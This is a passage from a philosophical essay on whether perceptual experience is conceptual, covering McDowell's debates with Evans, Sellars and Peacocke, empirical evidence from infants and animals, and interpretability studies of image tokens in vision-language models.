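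The comparison is not quite fair to Evans, because the cyclist is unaware of most of what controls her balance, whereas the woman is aware of how the mug looks. If someone asks why she thinks it is blue, she can point and say "Because it looks like that". McDowell would answer that anything she can point to and talk about in this way has conceptual content. But people can use concepts to talk about things that have no conceptual content. A hiker can cite a hoofprint as her reason for believing that a deer came past. The hoofprint has no content, and it is her belief about the hoofprint that supports her conclusion. If experience were like that, Davidson would be right. Evans can say that experience, unlike a hoofprint, already represents the mug as being a certain way, and that the woman needs no belief about her experience to take it at face value.

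The argument about excuses works well against the traditional Given, because something with no content cannot favour one belief over another. But an experience that represents the mug as blue does favour one belief over another, so against Evans, McDowell needs the additional claim that an experience can be someone's reason only if she has the concepts needed to specify its content. People must plausibly be able to say something about their reasons, but it doesn't follow that they could not have had the experience without the concepts they use to describe it.

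Evans had other grounds for his view, including the fineness of colour experience and what people share with animals, and those need evidence from perception. McDowell can answer one of his reasons directly. Evans pointed out that an illusion persists even when people know it is one, which suggests that experience is independent of judgment. McDowell agrees, but says we should expect this if concepts operate in experience without our choosing.

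The American philosopher Hilary Putnam once supported McDowell's claim that having experiences depends on having concepts. He withdraws that support in *Sensation and Apperception*, after what he describes as more than seventeen years of thinking about McDowell's *Mind and World*, though he still calls the book pathbreaking.

### What "conceptual all the way out" means

People often sum up McDowell's view in the phrase "conceptual all the way out". Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his work on skilled action, often criticised it. *Battle of Myths* (2019) recounts that in 2005 Dreyfus attributed to McDowell the idea that "perception is conceptual all the way out" and called it the myth of the mental. He meant the assumption that whatever makes sense to us, even when we see things or act skilfully, must be at least implicitly conceptual.

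"Out" here means from thinking towards the world. On Evans's theory, tracing the woman's belief back to the mug leads from a conceptual judgment to a nonconceptual experience and then to the mug. McDowell leaves no nonconceptual layer between her thinking and what she sees. In *Mind and World* he goes further and says that the conceptual has no outer boundary, because what she sees, that the mug is blue, is also something she can think. He means only that facts are the kind of thing people can think, not that mugs are made of thoughts, and he accepts that the mug would be blue even if nobody had ever thought about it. The world therefore limits her thinking from outside, although everything in it can be thought.

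The claim is about what perception makes available to the person, not about the retina or the early stages of vision, which McDowell leaves to science. It can be true even if she says nothing to herself as she looks and makes no judgment.

*Offenheit zur Welt. Die Auflösung des Dualismus von Begriff und Anschauung*, a German article whose main title means "openness to the world", argues in three steps that experience is conceptual throughout. We can make sense of the mind's being open to the world only if human perception is a rational power. Using a rational power involves using conceptual capacities. And whatever involves using conceptual capacities has conceptual content. The last step is the doubtful one, because "involves" can mean more than one thing. A trained wine taster draws on concepts like "tannic" as she drinks. These concepts may alter the taste itself, or they may only prepare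 her to classify a taste she would have had anyway. Evans could agree that perception involves concepts in the sense that it makes information ready for them. To reach McDowell's conclusion, one has to show that concepts help make up the content of the experience.

### The cardinal

In "Avoiding the Myth of the Given" (2008), McDowell gave up two assumptions he had made in *Mind and World*. He had assumed that an experience has the content of a complete proposition, such as "the mug is blue", and that this content must include everything the experience allows a person to know without inference.

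In his example, a birdwatcher sees a cardinal in good light and knows at once what it is, without working it out from its features as a beginner might with a field guide. According to McDowell's earlier view, the concept of a cardinal must be part of the content of her experience. In 2008 he thinks it more natural to say that her experience presents the bird to her, and her ability to recognize cardinals then enables her to know what it is. Experience may present the bird in just the same way to a friend beside her who cannot tell one bird from another.

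The two friends share what McDowell, following Kant, calls an intuition, which is the sensory presence of an object to a subject. An intuition differs from a judgment as "this cube" differs from "this is a cube". Someone who says only "this cube" picks out an object but claims nothing about it that could be true or false. The content of a visual intuition includes colour and what McDowell calls ways of occupying space, such as shape, size, position and movement. When the object is an animal, he thinks the content may also include postures like perching and movements like hopping.

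In the birdwatcher's intuition, the redness, the crest and the perching all belong to one bird. McDowell follows Kant in thinking that the mind unifies the parts of an intuition in the same way as the parts of a judgment, which is one reason he still calls intuitions conceptual. He also holds that every aspect of an intuition's content is already in a form that could become the content of a concept. The birdwatcher may have no word for the exact curve of the crest, but she could attend to it, decide to call it a "quiff", and judge that another bird has a quiff too. She would then have a new concept, but the curve would already have been in her experience. People never find words for most of what they see, and McDowell does not think they need to.

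On this account, the birdwatcher can come to know something about the bird she sees in two ways. She can judge that it is red by picking out something already in the content of her intuition, or judge that it is a cardinal by adding something that was not in that content but that the bird's presence entitles her to add.

The revised view is more believable as a description of what it is like to see a bird, but it is harder to distinguish from its rival. Evans could agree that people can coin words for what they see, since he thought that judgment turns nonconceptual information into conceptual thought. Before the birdwatcher came up with "quiff", she had no concept of the curve of the crest, so by the usual definition the curve was part of the nonconceptual content of her experience. Some nonconceptualists have responded by looking for content that no concept could capture, which would clearly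 distinguish their view from McDowell's. But Evans's view does not obviously require such content.

McDowell can still say that he and Evans disagree. He thinks the curve was in the right form before there was a word for it, and that it had this form only because the birdwatcher can think and speak. But this claim is about how being able to use concepts at all affects perception. It no longer depends on which concepts she has, the main subject of the debate until then.

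### Whether the revision undermines the original argument

The cardinal example also raises a problem about justification. Gersel, Jensen and Thaning (2017), in *McDowell's new conceptualism*, start from the requirement that a rational person be able to appreciate that her grounds for a judgment are good enough. They trace the original case for conceptualism to what they call the Comparison Model. On this model, the woman can appreciate that her experience supports her belief because the two have matching contents. She sees that the mug is blue, and she believes that it is blue.

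In the revised account, an experience can be a good ground for a belief without sharing its content. The birdwatcher believes that the bird is a cardinal, but the content of her experience doesn't include its being a cardinal. McDowell still says that the experience entitles her to the belief and that she doesn't infer it. Gersel and colleagues conclude that the revision conflicts with the argument that led McDowell to conceptualism. If an ability to recognize cardinals can take someone from an experience that doesn't involve the concept of a cardinal to the belief that a bird is a cardinal, an ability to recognize colours might take someone from a nonconceptual experience to the belief that a mug is blue.

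One response is to undo the revision. *Two Versions of the Conceptual Content of Experience* (2019) objects to both of McDowell's retractions and argues that his first account was better. If the birdwatcher's experience includes the concept of a cardinal, it matches her belief again. But then her experience differs in content from her friend's, even though they are looking at the same bird from the same bench. That could be true, because birds may look different to people who have learned to identify them, but the argument then depends on a claim about perceptual learning that philosophers cannot establish by reflection alone.

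McDowell could also find a motive for conceptualism in the contrast between the birdwatcher and people who sort day-old chicks by sex. Before the birdwatcher can recognize the bird, she must have it in view as one thing that she can ask about, with a colour and a place on the branch. If someone challenges her, she can point to its red feathers and crest. As philosophers usually tell the story, chick sorters are right nearly every time but cannot see anything that they would count as showing that a chick is male. McDowell could say that if experience were nonconceptual, we would all be in the chick sorters' position.

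This is a better argument than the one from matching contents, because it explains why the birdwatcher's knowledge is different from a reliable hunch. But the difference is that she consciously sees the features she can cite, and Evans's theory also allows for conscious experience that is available to thought. McDowell would need to show that features can be present to someone in this way only if concepts have already shaped the experience, and the birdwatcher example does not show that.

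*Intuitional Content or Avoiding the Myth of the Given* (2024) raises a different objection. It reads McDowell as claiming that what we most fundamentally experience is an unvarying level of simple objects and their sensible properties, which is the ultimate ground of our knowledge. It also reads him as claiming that experience is conceptual throughout. It argues that intuitional content would then be incoherent, because it would have to be necessary and immune to revision, like a purely formal concept, and also respond to experience, as empirical concepts do.

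Colour illustrates the problem. If experience always presents colours in the same terms, whatever people come to believe about light and surfaces, it starts to resemble a foundation that does not depend on anything else they know. But if people can revise those terms as they learn more, experience of colours is no longer the invariable ground that the first claim describes.

McDowell does not have to accept the first claim in this form. Seeing a particular red bird can be someone's ultimate reason for a belief even if people later revise their concept of red, for example by deciding that colours depend more on lighting than they had supposed. He can also distinguish the form of an intuition from what it presents. Whatever we see may have to appear as an object with properties, but this requirement does not determine which properties the bird has, so it cannot be a foundation for any belief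 about the bird. These replies remove the contradiction but do not explain why colour and shape are in the content of experience while being a cardinal is not, or why perching might be. McDowell draws that line by appeal to Kant and to a traditional list of what the senses can detect, and someone who sees birds every day might reasonably draw it elsewhere.

### McDowell and Sellars on sensation

McDowell took much of this from Sellars. The idea that an experience can contain a claim comes from *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*. In *Science and Metaphysics* (1968), Sellars also interpreted some of Kant's intuitions as conceptual representations of a "this-such", as in "this cube". McDowell adopted a similar view forty years later. They disagree about whether perception also needs anything nonconceptual.

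Sellars thought that an account of experience needs sensations as a separate ingredient, partly to explain why John's seeing a tie differs from his merely thinking about one. McDowell, who has called Sellars's sensations "idle wheels", explains the difference without them. He holds that when John sees the tie, his concepts operate in his sensory awareness of it.

Willem de Vries, an American philosopher who defends Sellars on this point, identifies two worries behind this remark. McDowell fears that if sensation makes its own contribution, experience will be just a sensation and a thought that happen to occur together. He also fears that this would reintroduce the Given.

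The second worry seems misplaced, because something is Given only if it is supposed to justify, and Sellars's sensations justify nothing. The worry about unity is more serious, but a Sellarsian can try to answer it by describing how sensations and thoughts work together. Sensations vary with the colours and shapes of things, and they prompt and continue to guide thoughts about those colours and shapes. If John turns the tie over, his sensations change and his thought changes with them. That seems a reasonable kind of unity for an experience. McDowell says that concepts operate in sensory awareness but does not explain what makes awareness sensory. He could reply that explaining this is a task for science and that he only denies that we need Sellars's sensations to understand how thought can be about objects.

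Sellars and McDowell also disagree about whether sensation constrains thought from outside. In *Science and Metaphysics*, Sellars says that sheer receptivity guides thought "from without". This guidance is causal, so it gives nobody a reason, but it keeps thought in line with the world. McDowell thinks the tie itself can provide this constraint. When John sees the tie, it is present to him, and his thinking is answerable to it without any nonconceptual state in between.

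Sellars and McDowell also define the Given slightly differently. For Sellars, even a claim expressed in words would be Given if someone could know it independently of everything else they know. In 2008 McDowell defined the Given as what is supposed to be available for a person's knowledge even though receiving it does not draw on the abilities that this kind of knowledge requires. Both definitions rule out justification by bare sensations, and McDowell agrees with Sellars that nobody could have the concept of green without knowing a good deal else. But for McDowell, John's reason for believing that a tie is green can simply be that he sees that it is. John must know something about light to see this, much as the traveller must be able to read to learn from a timetable, but he does not have to cite his own reliability as part of his case.

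That is an improvement on Sellars, because it fits what people say when someone asks how they know the colour of a tie. McDowell does less well on what nonconceptual states contribute to thought. Sellars thinks that sensations can help connect the word "green" with green things even though they give nobody a reason to believe anything. To rule this out, McDowell has to show not only that sensations cannot justify beliefs, but also that thinking can be about ties only if experience gives the thinker reasons. For the second claim, he relies on the same intuition he used against Davidson.

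## Evidence from human and animal perception

Evans had two further reasons to think that experience is nonconceptual. People can tell apart more shades of colour than they have concepts for, and animals and infants see things although they lack most or all of adults' concepts. If anyone can have an experience without the concepts needed to specify its content, conceptualism is false as a claim about all experience. Whether anyone can is at least partly an empirical question.

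### More shades than concepts

A woman looking at two paint chips, in the shades red₂₇ and red₂₉, sees a difference that her concept RED cannot capture. The same argument applies to the exact curve of a vase or the pitch of a note.

McDowell replies that this overlooks a kind of concept. Looking at the first chip, the woman can think "I'd like the kitchen to be that shade". Her thought is as exact as her experience, because the chip fixes which shade she means. McDowell accepts that nobody has all these concepts in advance, but says "we do have whichever we need, exactly when we need them".

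He also requires that the woman be able to keep the shade in mind for at least a short time after the chip has gone, and to recognize it if she sees it again. If she could think of the shade only while the chip was in front of her, he doubts that she would have a concept at all. She would be like Wittgenstein's man who says "I know how tall I am" and puts his hand on top of his head to prove it.

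In *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience* (2001), Sean Kelly uses this condition against McDowell. He imagines someone who reliably tells two chips of similar colour apart when she sees them side by side. An examiner then shows her one of them ten times, asking each time whether it is the one that was on her left. She says yes five times and no five times. By McDowell's condition she has no concept of that shade, yet she must have seen it, since she could tell it from its neighbour. Kelly thinks this is common, as when people buying paint choose between two chips, drop them, and then can't tell which one they preferred.

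Kelly's argument needs only the possibility of such a person, because McDowell claims that experience must be conceptual. Seeing a shade doesn't seem to guarantee remembering it, even briefly. A conceptualist could answer that the person has a single experience, of the difference between the chips, and has a concept of that difference. Kelly isn't sure how to rule this out, but suspects that people can also see differences they couldn't recognize later.

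Abath (2005) argues in *Nonconceptual Content, Fineness of Grain and Recognitional Capacities* that actual people may still meet McDowell's condition. McDowell's critics often cite the philosopher Diana Raffman, who held that people can discriminate far more shades than they can identify from memory. Abath replies that Raffman was writing about long-term memory, whereas McDowell's condition only requires people to remember a shade for a few seconds. He cites the psychologist Diana Deutsch, who found that most listeners can easily tell whether two musical tones are the same or a semitone apart, even with six seconds of silence between them. Abath expects the same to hold for colours.

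This is weak evidence about shades. A semitone is the distance between neighbouring keys on a piano, and most people can hear much smaller differences than that. The critics meant shades that people can barely tell apart side by side. The American philosopher Ned Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, also cites evidence that perceptual information decays rapidly in the first half second. So the woman probably keeps the shade in mind for a moment, but less exactly than she saw it.

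In *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?* (2001), the philosopher Christopher Peacocke argues that even a perfect memory would not help McDowell's view, because someone seeing a shade for the first time has nothing to recognize but already sees exactly that shade. Peacocke would drop McDowell's condition that she be able to recognize the shade later. He thinks a person can have a thought about "that shade" that is available to her only while she is looking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Demonstrative concepts without reidentification* (2006) considers several versions of the condition and concludes that having a demonstrative concept requires none of them.

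Without the condition, the woman does have a concept of the shade. But she then seems able to think "that shade" only because she already sees the shade, and if so, the concept cannot be what gives her experience its content. McDowell's ally Bill Brewer answers that neither the experience nor the concept comes first, because experiencing the shade just is having a content that includes the concept "that shade". This answer is consistent, but it restates conceptualism without giving a reason to believe it.

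Peacocke makes a similar point about learning. Suppose a child learns the concept of a pyramid by looking at one. What she sees must make it rational for her to apply the concept. But her experience cannot already include the concept, or she would have had nothing to learn.

Kelly came to think that fineness of grain was a distraction. In *The Non-conceptual Content of Perceptual Experience* (2001), he describes his office wall, which looks the same shade of white all over although part of it is better lit. The two parts still look different in some way, but "that colour" cannot express the difference because the colour is the same. A conceptualist can add a concept of the lighting, as in "that colour, in shadow". Kelly expects such additions to continue indefinitely, because there is no fixed list of the circumstances that affect how a colour looks.

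These arguments count more strongly against *Mind and World* than against McDowell's later view. In the later view, an intuition's content need only be in a form that could become the content of a concept, so the woman can see red₂₇ without having a concept of it. The appeal to "that shade" was a weak argument for conceptualism even before this change. At best it shows that people have a concept for every shade they see, but conceptualism says that they could not see the shades without one.

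### What people share with cats

A cat watching a bird on a lawn presumably sees it as in a certain direction and at a certain distance. If cats have no concepts, the cat's experience is nonconceptual. And if people see distance and direction in the same way, some of the content of their experience is nonconceptual too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peacocke now considers this the most important argument for nonconceptual content.

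McDowell writes that "it is a plain fact that we share perception with mere animals", and he rejects Descartes's idea that animals are automata. But his conceptualism applies only to rational subjects. Cats and people are both sensitive to their surroundings, but this sensitivity takes a different form in people because they have learned to speak and to give reasons. On this view, an adult does not have a cat's experience with concepts added on top. Similarly, someone who can read does not usually see a street sign as meaningless marks and then work out what they say.

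Peacocke finds this hard to accept, since it implies that a cat cannot see a wall as two metres away in the same sense as its owner can. (The cat doesn't think of the distance in metres, but the owner's experience isn't in metres either.) He also points out that the brain structures involved are similar in the two species. This makes a shared kind of experience likely but doesn't prove it, because McDowell can say that the same structures do something different in a creature that reasons.

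Peacocke also agrees with McDowell that animals without concepts do not think of the world as objective. A creature might see that three stones are in a line without having any idea that there are other ways of finding this out. A child who lays a stick along the stones to check does have that idea, and she treats their being in a line as a fact that holds however anyone discovers it. Peacocke thinks that treating it this way is part of having the concept of being in a line, and that nonconceptual perception does not provide it. He and McDowell disagree about whether adult human experience still contains the kind of perception these animals have.

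Researchers cannot settle that question from facts about cats alone. Studies of infants are more useful, because infants later acquire concepts and researchers can examine what changes in their perception when they do.

### Infants who see colours but do not use them

Block looks for perceivers who sort colours into categories but do not use those categories in thought. He uses "concept" to mean a representation that functions in thinking, reasoning, deciding and the like. A colour category that affects only how things look would therefore not be a concept, even if it closely matched the adult's concept RED.

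Infants cannot say what they see, but they look at a repeated colour for less and less time, and look longer when something seems new. Skelton and colleagues used this in 2017 to map the colour categories of infants aged four to six months. They showed an infant one colour repeatedly, then showed it next to another and measured whether she looked longer at the new one. If she showed no preference, they took the two colours to belong to one category for her, even if infants could tell them apart when both were in view.

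Skelton and colleagues tested infants who had not been taught any colour words and found that they had five colour categories, roughly red, yellow-brown, green, blue and purple. Four of the five boundaries matched ones common in the world's languages. The researchers suggest that most of the categories come from the way early vision compares red with green and blue with yellow.

Other experiments tested whether infants can use colour to tell objects apart. In 1999 Teresa Wilcox showed infants an object that passed behind a narrow screen, and then a different object came out the other side. Infants of 4.5 months looked longer when a box went in and a ball came out. At 7.5 months they also looked longer when a truck followed a duck. Infants did not look longer until 11.5 months when a green ball followed a red one.

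The object in Wilcox's experiment is out of sight so briefly that the infants may not have had to think about it. In 2000, Tremoulet, Leslie and Hall tested infants with a longer delay. Twelve-month-olds saw a disc come out from behind a screen and go back, and then a triangle do the same. The triangle's trip took about four seconds, so they had to remember the disc for at least that long. When the screen was lifted, they looked longer if one of the objects had changed shape, but not if it had changed colour. In similar experiments, infants who saw two objects of different shapes come out one at a time expected to find two objects behind the screen. Before 12 months, they did not expect two if the objects differed only in colour.

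Jean-Rémy Hochmann tried to teach 12-month-olds that when two figures on a screen had the same shape, an attractive toy would appear on a particular side. The infants learned to look there in advance, but did not reliably learn the equivalent rule for two figures of the same colour. Block acknowledges that this finding comes from a doctoral thesis and that a different method might have given a different result.

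Block concludes that infants between six and eleven months see colours in categories without normally using any concepts of colour. A follower of McDowell might object that infants are not in the space of reasons, so whatever they do with colours is not perception in the relevant sense. Block answers that a baby who gets bored with green and turns to look at something else is showing an interest in what she sees, so it seems that the baby herself sees the colour, and not just a mechanism inside her.

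Infants' failure to use colour is weak evidence that they have no concept of it. Wilcox found that they began to use it after a little training, in which she showed them a red cup pouring salt and a green cup hammering a peg. After two such demonstrations, infants of 9.5 months looked longer when a red ball turned into a green one, and after three, so did infants of 7.5 months. Perhaps most babies disregard colour because nothing in their lives depends on it. Adults have colour concepts, yet they too often miss colour changes in displays with several moving objects.

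Block can accept this, because he claims only that the infants see colours without activating any colour concepts they may have. The experiments support that claim fairly well. His evidence from colour words is less helpful. In 1980 Mabel Rice needed more than 1,000 trials over several weeks to teach most of a group of two- and three-year-olds the difference between "red" and "green". But Nancy Soja later found that many two-year-olds who did not know the words could use colour to tell their own toy from the experimenter's, so they seem to have had the concepts before the words.

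Block needs further evidence to show that adults also see colours nonconceptually. He describes a former expert in car paint who had a stroke that damaged language areas of his brain. The man could say that flamingos are pink, and could give the typical colours of 16 out of 20 objects from their names alone. But he could hardly name any colour he was looking at, apart from black, white and grey. He worked out that a red sample must be red because it was the colour of blood. He still scored at the low end of the normal range when picking out pairs of colours from the same category, and his success with a colour on this task did not predict whether he could name it.

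This suggests that sorting colours by eye does not depend on naming them. It may still depend on concepts, since the man could compare what he saw with blood and draw a conclusion. Block also cites a study that recorded electrical activity from the scalps of adults looking at coloured patterns. The researchers could best tell which colour a person was seeing from activity over the visual areas at the back of the head, and found little or no usable signal over the frontal areas associated with thought. McDowell could reply that he never said where in the brain concepts operate. His claim is about what a person can do with what she sees, which these recordings do not measure.

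### A recent defence of concepts in perception

Berger and Rosenthal (2025), in *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, argue that perception sometimes, but not always, involves the same kind of conceptual content as thought. When someone sees a colour or a shape, they say, she is in a state with a "mental quality" that lets her tell that colour or shape from others. They identify each mental quality by its position in a space of these qualities. For colour, the space has dimensions of hue, saturation and brightness, and it mirrors the space of colours that the person can discriminate. A mental quality represents the colour it corresponds to, and it can be inaccurate.

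Seeing a dog as a dog takes more than having certain mental qualities. Dogs vary widely in appearance, and the same dog looks different from different angles, so no fixed set of mental qualities goes with seeing one. A dummy might also produce the same mental qualities as a real dog. Berger and Rosenthal conclude that the perceiver must also conceptualize what she sees, and that this is why seeing a dog entitles her to think there is a mammal in front of her.

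Block would call this a judgment that follows the perception. He asks why, if the concept of a pine tree were part of seeing a pine, we can't see something as *not* a pine tree, as we can think that it isn't one. Berger and Rosenthal could answer that concepts are more constrained in perception than in thought, because the mental qualities largely determine which concepts are applied. But then it is hard to say how a concept that is part of seeing would differ from a quick judgment that seeing causes.

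Both sides cite the same 1986 experiment, in which Arend and Reeves asked people to match colours under different lighting. People did better when told to make two patches look as if they were cut from the same paper than when told to match the colours as they appeared. Berger and Rosenthal take this to show that seeing a colour as belonging to an object involves concepts. Block thinks the two instructions may have led people to reason differently about what they saw.

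Fineness of grain is no problem for Berger and Rosenthal's view, on which there is a mental quality for every shade a person can see. They add that people can pick out shades with comparative concepts, such as "a bit brighter than that tomato". They suggest that Block's infants may simply lack the attention needed to keep track of colours, and that many infants and animals have some concepts anyway. They mention one view on which a creature has concepts if it can infer one thing from another, and they consider McDowell's language requirement far too strict.

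This supports the idea that infants think, but not McDowell's view. Berger and Rosenthal agree with Block that someone can see a patch of red without using any concept, although adults usually conceptualize it as well. They are reluctant to call mental qualities nonconceptual content, but what they describe fits the usual definition. So even these defenders of concepts in perception give up the claim that experience is conceptual throughout. And on the undemanding view of concepts they mention, having concepts no longer implies being able to justify anything, and that link to justification was McDowell's reason for wanting concepts in experience.

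### Whether nonconceptual experience can justify a belief

The experiments bear on both the content and the format of representations, which are easily confused. The content of a representation is how the world has to be for it to be accurate, and its format is how it is built. A map and a written sentence can both place a bridge north of a church, but their formats differ. Block argues that perception has a picture-like format and thought a sentence-like one, but he thinks they can share content. "That circle" and "That is a circle" are both correct if the object is a circle, although only the second can be a premise in an argument. Block therefore considers the perceptual state nonconceptual, but not its content.

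McDowell uses almost the same pair of phrases, "this cube" and "this is a cube", to describe intuitions, which he calls conceptual. So he and Block agree that experience does not have the form of a sentence. They disagree about whether an adult could have such an experience without being able to think and speak. Tests of fine discrimination, in people or in models, do not address that question.

They also do not show whether the experience justifies anything. Block thinks that perceptions are not reasons for beliefs, because reasons are premises, but that they can be grounds on which people form reasons. Peacocke goes further and holds that a nonconceptual experience can itself make a judgment rational. His example is a square tile standing on one corner. It looks like a diamond to someone who sees it as symmetrical about the lines through its corners, and like a square to someone who sees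 it as symmetrical about the lines through the middles of its sides. Neither experience requires a concept of symmetry. But according to Peacocke, part of having the concept SQUARE is being ready to apply it when something looks symmetrical about the lines through the middles of its sides. If the experience is accurate, the judgment is true, so the step from experience to judgment is a good one.

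Brewer objects that a person must also recognize her reason as a reason. If her experience is conceptual, she understands its content just by having it, and can see what it supports. If it is not, he thinks she would need an extra belief that experiences of this sort usually go with squares, and all the justification would come from that belief. Peacocke replies that she can ask herself whether something's looking that way is a reason to think it square. "That way" expresses a concept, but the look it refers to need not be conceptual. The question is about the tile and how it looks, so she does not need a theory of her own experiences to answer it.

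Robert Hanna, a philosopher who defends a Kantian form of nonconceptualism, denies that such a view involves the Given. He thinks McDowell's charge applies only to an old view on which the senses deliver unstructured sensations for concepts to organize. For Hanna, nonconceptual content already represents things as laid out in space around the perceiver's body, and it guides what she does with them. He argues that there must be such content because someone can follow a lecture on bachelors while seeing clearly which way the lecturer's hands are circling. She is using her concepts to follow the lecture, so something else must be responsible for what she sees of the hands. Hanna holds that such content can justify beliefs without inference, and he speaks of "the body's own reasons".

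The lecture example is not convincing, because McDowell thinks that concepts operate in experience without our choosing or attending to them. They could operate in the listener's experience of the hands while the listener thinks about bachelors. McDowell can also answer the main point, because a structured experience fits his 2008 definition of the Given as well as a raw sensation does, if its structure does not depend on the perceiver's ability to reason. The body's own reasons sound like the adjustments McDowell's cyclist makes.

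Hanna is right that nonconceptual content differs from the bare sensations that Sellars attacked. McDowell's wider definition of the Given does cover it, but letting it justify beliefs is a mistake only if reasons must be conceptual, which the two sides dispute. On Peacocke's account, the look of the tile makes the judgment "That's square" rational only for someone who has the concept SQUARE, so merely receiving it does not justify a belief. A baby without that concept could see the tile in the same way and have no justification for believing anything.

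Sellars would still ask what entitles the woman to trust how the tile looks. If she needs to know something about the light and her eyesight, her experience justifies her belief only with the help of other knowledge, so it is not a case of the Given. If she needs no such knowledge, Sellars would object to the account, and he would object just as much if her experience were conceptual.

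## What is encoded in the image tokens inside a model

One premise of the argument against grounding by images is that a model's visual input is nonconceptual. This premise is hard to deny for pixels, but it looks less secure for the visual tokens inside the language model if they resemble the vectors the model computes for words. Several research groups have measured this resemblance, and a few have changed the tokens to see how the model's answers are affected.

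### Three ways to find a token's nearest words

A visual token is typically a list of about four thousand numbers, and nobody can tell what it encodes by looking at them. Researchers instead search for words whose vectors point in a similar direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(h, r) = (h · r) / (‖h‖ ‖r‖)

where h is the visual token and r is the vector of a word. It is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and it ignores their lengths.

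EmbeddingLens, the simplest method, compares a visual token with the language model's table of word vectors. In this table, "stories" has the same vector whether the phrase is "bedtime stories" or "a building with many stories". LogitLens instead uses the table that turns the last layer's output into a score for every possible next token. Multiplying a visual token from a given layer by this table gives the words the model would be most likely to produce next if it stopped at that layer.

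Krojer and colleagues argue that neither table is the natural comparison, because a word's vector changes inside the model as it takes in context. For their own method, LatentLens, they ran about three million short image descriptions through each language model and stored the word vectors at eight layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary entry at each layer. For any visual token, they can then look up the five stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity, from any layer, and read each word in its original description.

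In one example, the researchers take the visual token for a patch on a church tower at a given layer and compare it with every vector in the store. One of the nearest is the vector for "clocks" in the phrase "large tower with clocks". A language model processes text from left to right, so this vector reflects the words "large tower with" as well as "clocks". The matches for the patch are accurate at every layer. LogitLens also gives some sensible words for the patch at a late layer, but its results often include word fragments, punctuation and unrelated Chinese characters.

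LatentLens and LogitLens also differ on a picture of printed text. For a patch with the word "couch", the nearest word in LatentLens is "couch", while LogitLens gives "es" or "potato", which are good continuations of "couch" but are not in the picture. LogitLens measures what would come next, so it only sometimes shows what a token encodes.

### How many tokens have a matching word

Krojer and colleagues tested 15 vision-language models. They made nine of these by pairing a frozen encoder with a frozen language model, and the other six, including LLaVA-1.5, were ready-made. For each model they sampled 100 patches. They gave GPT-5 the five words nearest to each patch's token, along with the picture, on which a red box marked the patch and its eight neighbours. A token counted as interpretable if GPT-5 judged that at least one of the words named something visible in the box, something conceptually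 related to it, or something elsewhere in the picture.

The researchers checked GPT-5's judgments against their own in 1,020 cases. They matched 84.4% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Averaged over the 15 models and all layers studied, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with LogitLens. LogitLens did much better near the output, reaching 60–80% in models built on the language model OLMo, but it stayed below 25% at early layers in all nine controlled models.

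The standard is lenient. A patch of sky could count because one of its five words is "trees" and there are trees at the bottom of the picture. But between 65% and 75% of the accepted words named something visible in the box. GPT-5 also accepted only about 12% of the tokens from one model after 100 training steps, when its projector had learned very little. So leniency accounts for only a small part of the 68%.

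LatentLens worked less well on some off-the-shelf models. It found 86% of tokens interpretable in Molmo-7B-D but only 33–35% in two much larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues traced the low scores to "hub neighbours", a few stored vectors that were nearest to most visual tokens whatever the picture showed. When they rescaled each dimension of the vectors to remove the hubs, interpretability stayed at roughly 50–80% across all layers. More of the tokens were therefore interpretable than the original scores indicated, but the hubs also show that a word can be nearest to a token for reasons unrelated to the picture.

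Halfway through the controlled models, the similarity between a visual token and even its nearest stored word was often only between 0.15 and 0.4. Two random directions in a space of four thousand dimensions would usually have a similarity very close to 0, so this is a definite resemblance, but it leaves most of the token's direction unexplained.

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, worked in the opposite direction. They took Gemma 3's text vector for a concept such as "Jupiter" and adjusted an image until its representation lined up with that vector. Even at the first layer, more than half of the resulting images had recognizable features of the animals, activities or seasons they were meant to match. Because this method doesn't rely on a store of descriptions or a search for nearest neighbours, it independently supports the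 finding that image and text representations resemble each other in early layers.

### Why visual tokens resemble the middle layers

Krojer and colleagues found that a visual token entering the language model resembles a word that has already passed through several layers more than a word just entering the model. When they joined OLMo to the encoder SigLIP, most of the stored vectors nearest to the entering visual tokens came from layer 8. With the language model Qwen2 and the same encoder, most came from layer 16. All six ready-made models showed a similar jump, which the researchers call the Mid-Layer Leap.

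Their explanation is that visual tokens already contain context when they enter the language model. The word "clocks" enters as a fixed row of the embedding table and only then picks up information from "large tower with". After four layers, a text token's similarity to its starting vector has often fallen below 0.4. A visual token has already taken in information from the rest of the picture inside the encoder, and in the controlled models its similarity to its starting vector often stays above 0.8 until the middle layers. This would also explain why EmbeddingLens misses so much, since it compares these visual tokens with word embeddings that have no context.

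Whatever sorting of the image into clocks and towers takes place, much of it happens before the language model begins. The measurements therefore do not fit the natural picture of a language model that receives something like raw sensations and gradually brings them under concepts.

The stability of the tokens is weaker evidence. In these models, the vectors for visual tokens are often ten to a hundred times longer than those for text tokens. Each layer adds an update, and an update of a given size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. The visual tokens may therefore stay stable partly because the frozen layers can hardly change their direction. In Qwen2-VL, whose developers also trained the language model on images, the similarity of visual tokens to their starting vectors falls from 0.96 to 0.10.

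### An encoder without text, and the effect of the task

With the language model LLaMA3, LatentLens found 77.4% of the encoder DINOv2's tokens interpretable, compared with 62.3% of SigLIP's, even though DINOv2 learned from images alone and SigLIP learned from captions. For pictures of printed text, however, DINOv2's tokens matched generic words like "screenshot". Interpretable tokens also do not guarantee good descriptions, since captions from the models that used DINOv2 scored 4.3 to 4.5 out of 10, against 6.6 to 7.1 for the other models.

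The result suggests that an encoder can learn to separate clocks from windows without training on text. But the projector was trained on captions and might do some of the sorting itself. To test how much the projector matters, Krojer and colleagues replaced its three layers with a single matrix, which can only combine features that the encoder already supplies. Interpretability hardly changed. But they ran this test with CLIP, an encoder that was itself trained on captions, so it does not show how much the projector adds to DINOv2.

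They made several other changes to the same pairing of OLMo and CLIP:

| Change in training | Tokens interpretable | Top five words shared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – |
| Different random starting point | 72.7% | 2.5 |
| Single matrix as projector | 72.1% | 2.1 |
| One-sentence captions | 69.8% | 1.8 |
| Language model trained as well | 77.8% | 1.9 |
| "Top" or "bottom" task, language model frozen | 38.1% | 0.0 |
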